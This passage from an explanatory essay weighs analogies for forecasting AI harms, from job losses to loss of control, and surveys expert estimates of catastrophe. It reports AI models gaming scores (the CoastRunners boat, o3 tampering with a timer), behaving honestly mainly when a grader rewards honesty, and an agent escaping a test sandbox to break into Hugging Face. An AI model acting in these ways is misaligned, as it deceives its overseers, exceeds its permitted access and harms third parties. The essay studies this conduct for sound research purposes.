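| Through the predicted mechanism? | Partly | – |
| At the predicted scale? | Yes | No |
| At the predicted time? | Yes in the short term; the medium term is open | No |
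| To the predicted people? | Partly: young workers have lost ground | – |

The payroll study comes close to testing the condition directly. It separates occupations where AI mostly replaces human work from those where AI mostly assists it, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. The declines for young workers are concentrated in the first group. In the second, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The mechanism is rated only "partly" because slow adoption of AI by employers may also have preserved jobs.

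The condition therefore still seems to hold for most experienced workers, but it is failing for some people starting their careers. When cash machines took over counting money, the same tellers moved on to advising customers. In many offices, though, juniors do the routine tasks, such as summarising documents and writing first drafts, while seniors do the more valuable work of deciding what to do with them. AI can take over most of a junior's job while making the senior's more valuable.

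That also threatens the future supply of senior workers. Washington Monthly describes an argument by Matt Sigelman, head of the Burning Glass Institute, that the remaining jobs require experience newcomers can no longer get. Companies could train juniors differently, but each has a reason to let its competitors pay for it.

The condition may also stop holding for experienced workers as AI takes on whole assignments instead of single steps. By the earlier formula, demand must double to keep employment steady if a system does half the work in a job, and grow tenfold if it does 90%. Reassurance based on a machine's limits can become outdated, as the case of translators shows. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues cited an official projection that demand for translators would grow rapidly, partly because automatic translation was still limited. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later cut its ten-year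 growth forecast for translators to about 2%.

People disagree about how fast this will happen. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect companies to reorganise slowly. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a period that runs until 2030. By contrast, Fairlie and Wu note that OpenAI's Sam Altman has admitted that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he had expected.

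## Nuclear weapons, electricity and loss of control: harms without a close precedent

Forecasters who worry about jobs can look at what happened to weavers, bank tellers and factory workers. There is no such precedent for the most serious harm that people predict from AI, which is that AI systems will permanently escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. No technology has ever permanently taken power away from people or driven humanity extinct. People have lost control of particular inventions. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers, but administrators got rid of it within days.

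### The choice of precedent

A forecast of the risk that AI causes human extinction depends heavily on what the forecaster compares AI with. None of the thousands of earlier technologies has caused human extinction, so a forecaster who compares AI with them puts the risk near zero. The estimate is much higher if the comparison is with a more capable species encountering less capable ones, because humans have wiped out many animals, mostly without meaning to. AI is a technology today, and people disagree about whether it will ever be comparable to a more capable species.

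Years without a catastrophe are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even with a constant risk of 3.6% a year, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of going 81 years without such use. Capable AI agents have been in wide use for a far shorter time, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

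### What the nuclear analogy supports

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for a technology that could destroy civilisation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 works that compare AI with them. Writers usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to rival states and could do harm on a global scale.

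An argument that AI is dangerous can't use the last similarity as a premise, because that similarity is its conclusion. The other three don't lead to it. Satellites also came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses and matter to rival states, but nobody expects them to end civilisation. The chain reaction made the atomic bomb dangerous, and physicists could work out its effects in advance. In 1940, five years before anyone exploded a uranium bomb, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how powerful one would be. They underestimated the amount of uranium needed, but they had the right mechanism. No comparable calculation exists for an AI takeover.

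The nuclear analogy is more useful for predicting how competitors behave, because rivalry could work similarly in both cases. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. The comparison is still loose. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed don't consider competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

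Critics of the analogy with nuclear weapons point out that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the risk. Most of these differences concern how to control the technology, and few are reassuring. For example, some researchers want governments to control advanced computer chips as they control uranium, because both are physical and chips come from a few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. These are good objections to copying the nuclear inspection system, but they give no reason to think AI is safer than uranium.

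Hatz's main finding is that many writers use the analogy in ways that don't require a close resemblance. Some borrow vocabulary, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal in which rival states deter one another from seizing a lead by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings from failed policies. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Soviet spies also got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this as a warning against postponing AI safety work until a project is close to success, since rivals would then be close behind. These lessons are about what to do if AI is very dangerous, so someone who doubts that it is will learn little from them.

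### Electricity and "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

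The shared mechanism is that organisations change slowly, even when the technology improves quickly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only an estimated 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. One program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

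They predict from this that people and companies using AI for their own ends will cause familiar harms, such as inequality, worse working conditions and concentrated power. They also think that nuclear power is a better precedent than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe reactors, because a reactor accident would hurt the country where it happened.

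Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a takeover scenario on the grounds that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before organisations trusted it with important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they gave it important work. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. Their example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

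Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than through a sudden breakthrough of this kind. The three still expect the pace to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers leading AI agents wrote in initial tests. They also want society to rely on many defences, of which alignment is only one.

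*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI the same kind of thing as electricity, since the effects of something quite new might also be gradual at first. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves separate their argument about jobs from their argument about resilience to misuse, and note that many readers accept only the first. So although the survival of most office jobs up to 2026 fits the electricity comparison, it is hardly evidence about loss of control. Electricity also differs from AI in what Bartha would call a critical feature, since a generator can't pursue a goal, copy itself or behave differently when an inspector is watching.

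### Selective analogies and false detail

Some comparisons come from outside technology. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has repeated a comparison with people who raise a baby chimpanzee, which is charming at first but grows strong enough to tear off its owner's face. Critics ask why the animal should be a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy. The conclusion depends on which animal the speaker chooses, because nothing in the comparison shows which of the two AI resembles.

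Critics also object that a vivid analogy brings in details that may be false. Natural selection favoured humans who had many children, yet people now use contraception. By analogy, developers who reward an AI for one thing may get an AI that wants another. The example shows that this can happen, but it also suggests a creature that learned everything in one environment and then moved to another. Modern people grew up and learned in modern surroundings, whereas developers train a model and then release that same model to the public. Someone who estimates the chance of failure from the evolutionary story may be relying on a detail that doesn't carry over.

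People who reject analogies and extrapolate from current trends still have to choose which trends to extend and assume that the future will resemble the past. Their assumptions are easier to check, though, if they state them as numbers.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses analogy more defensibly. It divides the danger from superintelligence into thirteen ways things could go wrong and looks for historical precedents for each. In the first, a much more capable and better organised party arrives and rebuilds the world to suit itself, leaving the weaker party with no say. A precedent is a good answer to someone who calls such fears science fiction, because one real case refutes the claim that something can't happen.

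Precedents of failure alone don't show that failure is likely. The author accepted a reader's criticism that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. Ethiopia, for instance, defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and stayed independent while European powers colonised most of Africa. Without such cases, nobody can tell how often the stronger party wins. Thirteen precedents for separate failures also don't show that the failures would happen together or be irreversible.

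### Harms that nobody has imagined

A list of precedents can't include anything that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". It divides possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that have only been imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on recorded losses gives the second and third groups a probability of zero.

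Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team should write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. They model this on an American terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, lost business and injured workers in an imaginary attack. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the time and wind specified.

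With this much detail, experts can find the weak step in a story, and Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to calm some fears and raise new ones. But the insurers in the Atlanta exercise knew what the buildings were worth and how caesium spreads. An underwriter pricing an AI takeover would have no such data and no claims record to correct a bad estimate.

Some harms will surprise people anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI companions and chatbot-related psychosis surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. ELIZA had given some warning of AI companions, but few people were looking for it.

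### Testing an analogy on the present

Forecasters can learn before they know whether a catastrophe will happen, because a claim about a shared mechanism usually has implications they can check now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks two views of AI are equally likely. The chance of catastrophe is 30% on the first view and 1% on the second, which gives 15.5% overall. The person then observes something that was twice as likely on the first view. The odds become two to one in favor of that view, and the overall estimate rises to about 20%.

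Slow adoption of AI is weak evidence against a takeover, because people who fear one can also accept that companies are slow to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor offer sharper predictions, including that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments on political persuasion don't settle this, because participants risked nothing by changing their answer on a scale.

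The two sides also disagree about testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly behaved systems to fail in low-stakes settings, where people will notice and fix them. Pessimists expect some systems to behave well because someone is checking. Researchers can study whether existing models do this.

### The boat that never finished

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

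Earlier that year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had called such failures *reward hacking* in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They thought the failures would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. The argument assumes that training strengthens whatever raises the score, that the score always leaves out something the designers want, and that a more capable system finds more ways to exploit the omission. The analogy was strong because none of these assumptions is specific to boats. Alexander Pan and colleagues tested the argument in 2022 in four simulated settings, including traffic control. More capable agents often scored higher on a flawed measure while doing worse at the real task.

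Language models later did the same. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. When METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the timer. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could read their scoring code. Sycophancy has a similar origin, since a model that earns approval by flattering people is also exploiting a flawed score.

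The forecast therefore gets a yes for both occurrence and mechanism. It gave no scale, date or group of victims, so the other three questions can't be answered. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That now seems less likely, because o3 cheated and was also among the most capable models of its time. However, language models learn from a vast amount of human text before any training with rewards, so they aren't quite the agents Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

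### Models that aim to please the grader

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety company Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and acts accordingly. The boat is a poor guide to reward-seeking because it hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A language model may seek reward without hacking it. For example, it may see that it could cheat on a test, reason that the grader would probably notice, and do the work properly. It then behaves as intended, but only for as long as it expects an effective check.

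Good behaviour alone can't show which kind of model someone has. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They made two copies of a model and wrote two sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
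2. They trained each copy on one set, so that it would absorb the claims as background knowledge. A claim in the prompt might have looked like a test.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A model that follows its developers should side with the leadership, and a reward-seeker should side with the grader.

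They did this with versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run, which contained no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it expected honesty to score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training progressed, while its choices between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the researchers used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

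These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about the models people use. The versions of o3 were experimental, and safety training might have changed them. The effect also varied between tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training to show it, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

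If the o3 result generalises, it weakens the argument that organisations will discover a bad system while the stakes are low, because a competent reward-seeker would pass low-stakes tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial reply is that deception is an engineering problem and that defenders can examine a model from the inside. Højmark and colleagues in effect support this reply, since they detected a disposition that ordinary tests would miss. But they also warn that reward-seeking may be hard to remove, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model can earn the same score in training.

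### An escape in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 suggests what might happen when the checks fail. An OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated test of its hacking skills, used a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had loosened the agent's usual restrictions to see what it could do, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*.

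According to Meinke, the models broke in because they were pursuing a high score. Training had not rewarded them for attacking Hugging Face, so on this account they had learned a general aim and applied it in a new setting. This is plausible, but the agent was taking a hacking test with its restrictions loosened, so the incident is a poor guide to how an ordinary assistant behaves. People also regained control. However, the incident weakens one part of the comparison with nuclear power, because it harmed a different company from the one that ran the test.

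### Why a habit of seeking reward might spread

Two groups have tried to explain mathematically why training would make such a trait more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model considers what the grader wants in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. If a round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that considers the grader rises to 0.12 / 0.52, or 23%. A simple form of the *Price equation*, a formula from evolutionary biology, gives the same answer:

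change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward = 0.016 / 0.52 ≈ 0.03

Cov, the covariance, measures how far reward and the trait rise together. After ten such rounds, the share would be 61%.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning and find that it closely tracks how traits change in real language models. A trait spreads if it tends to appear in successful attempts, even if it doesn't cause the success and nobody meant to reward it.

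In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several models.

One such pressure may come from how widely a strategy works. Højmark and colleagues describe tracking the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trick works in only one environment, where each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5. A habit of guessing the grader's preferences works in every environment, but each round multiplies its odds by only 1.1. After ten rounds in the trick's environment, the trick's odds have grown 58-fold and the habit's 2.6-fold. If the developer instead trains for one round in each of ten environments, including that one,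 the trick's odds grow only 1.5-fold, while the habit's still grow 2.6-fold.

If real training works like this, varying the environments would not remove reward-seeking, although it is a standard remedy for narrow tricks. The same mathematics also applies to good traits. OpenAI has trained models on realistic situations that reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and found broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a smaller open model but got much weaker results on other models. Which traits spread depends on what developers reward and on whether their graders can tell honest answers from ones that only look honest.

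### From reward-seeking to catastrophe

The boat led researchers to expect a flaw that stronger systems turned out to have, but a permanent loss of control requires much more than that flaw. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the steps in a 2021 report and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at an advanced level | 65% |
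| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

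The experiments on reward-seeking bear mainly on the third step. If someone raised that step from 40% to 60% because of them and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's original overall estimate would go from 5% to just under 8%. The experiments provide much less evidence about the fifth step, which depends on how well people defend computer networks, money and weapons. It is also unclear whether a model that seeks a high score would seek power. It might seize control of the scoring process to guarantee its reward, or it might only cheat on its coding tasks for as long as people let it.

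The long chain can also mislead in the other direction. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so dividing a story into more steps tends to lower the overall probability. The steps may also share causes, as when a race between companies makes both unsafe systems and weak defences more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for this, but that is hard to do by intuition.

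### What experts expect

Some experts think disaster is almost certain on the present path. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Others think disaster is less likely than not, but still a substantial risk. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, whose earlier prediction about radiologists had been premature, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10–20%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than a takeover.

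Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability for AI risk. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a reference class, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Their median expectation is that people will stay in control. Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking, one possible mechanism for loss of control, and expect it to increase in future models as companies do more reinforcement learning.

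Larger groups give lower figures than the best-known pessimists, but they disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists debated with *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term political and economic events. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

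| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (2023) | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | 5% |
| AI researchers asked about loss of control (2023) | Failure to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

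The last two rows can't both be right. Failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. These numbers show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but the numbers are too sensitive to wording to measure how large it is.

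Participants in the tournament also forecast nearer events. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only a modest reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of long-term danger less, because a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it. The institute compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term danger and found no clear link.
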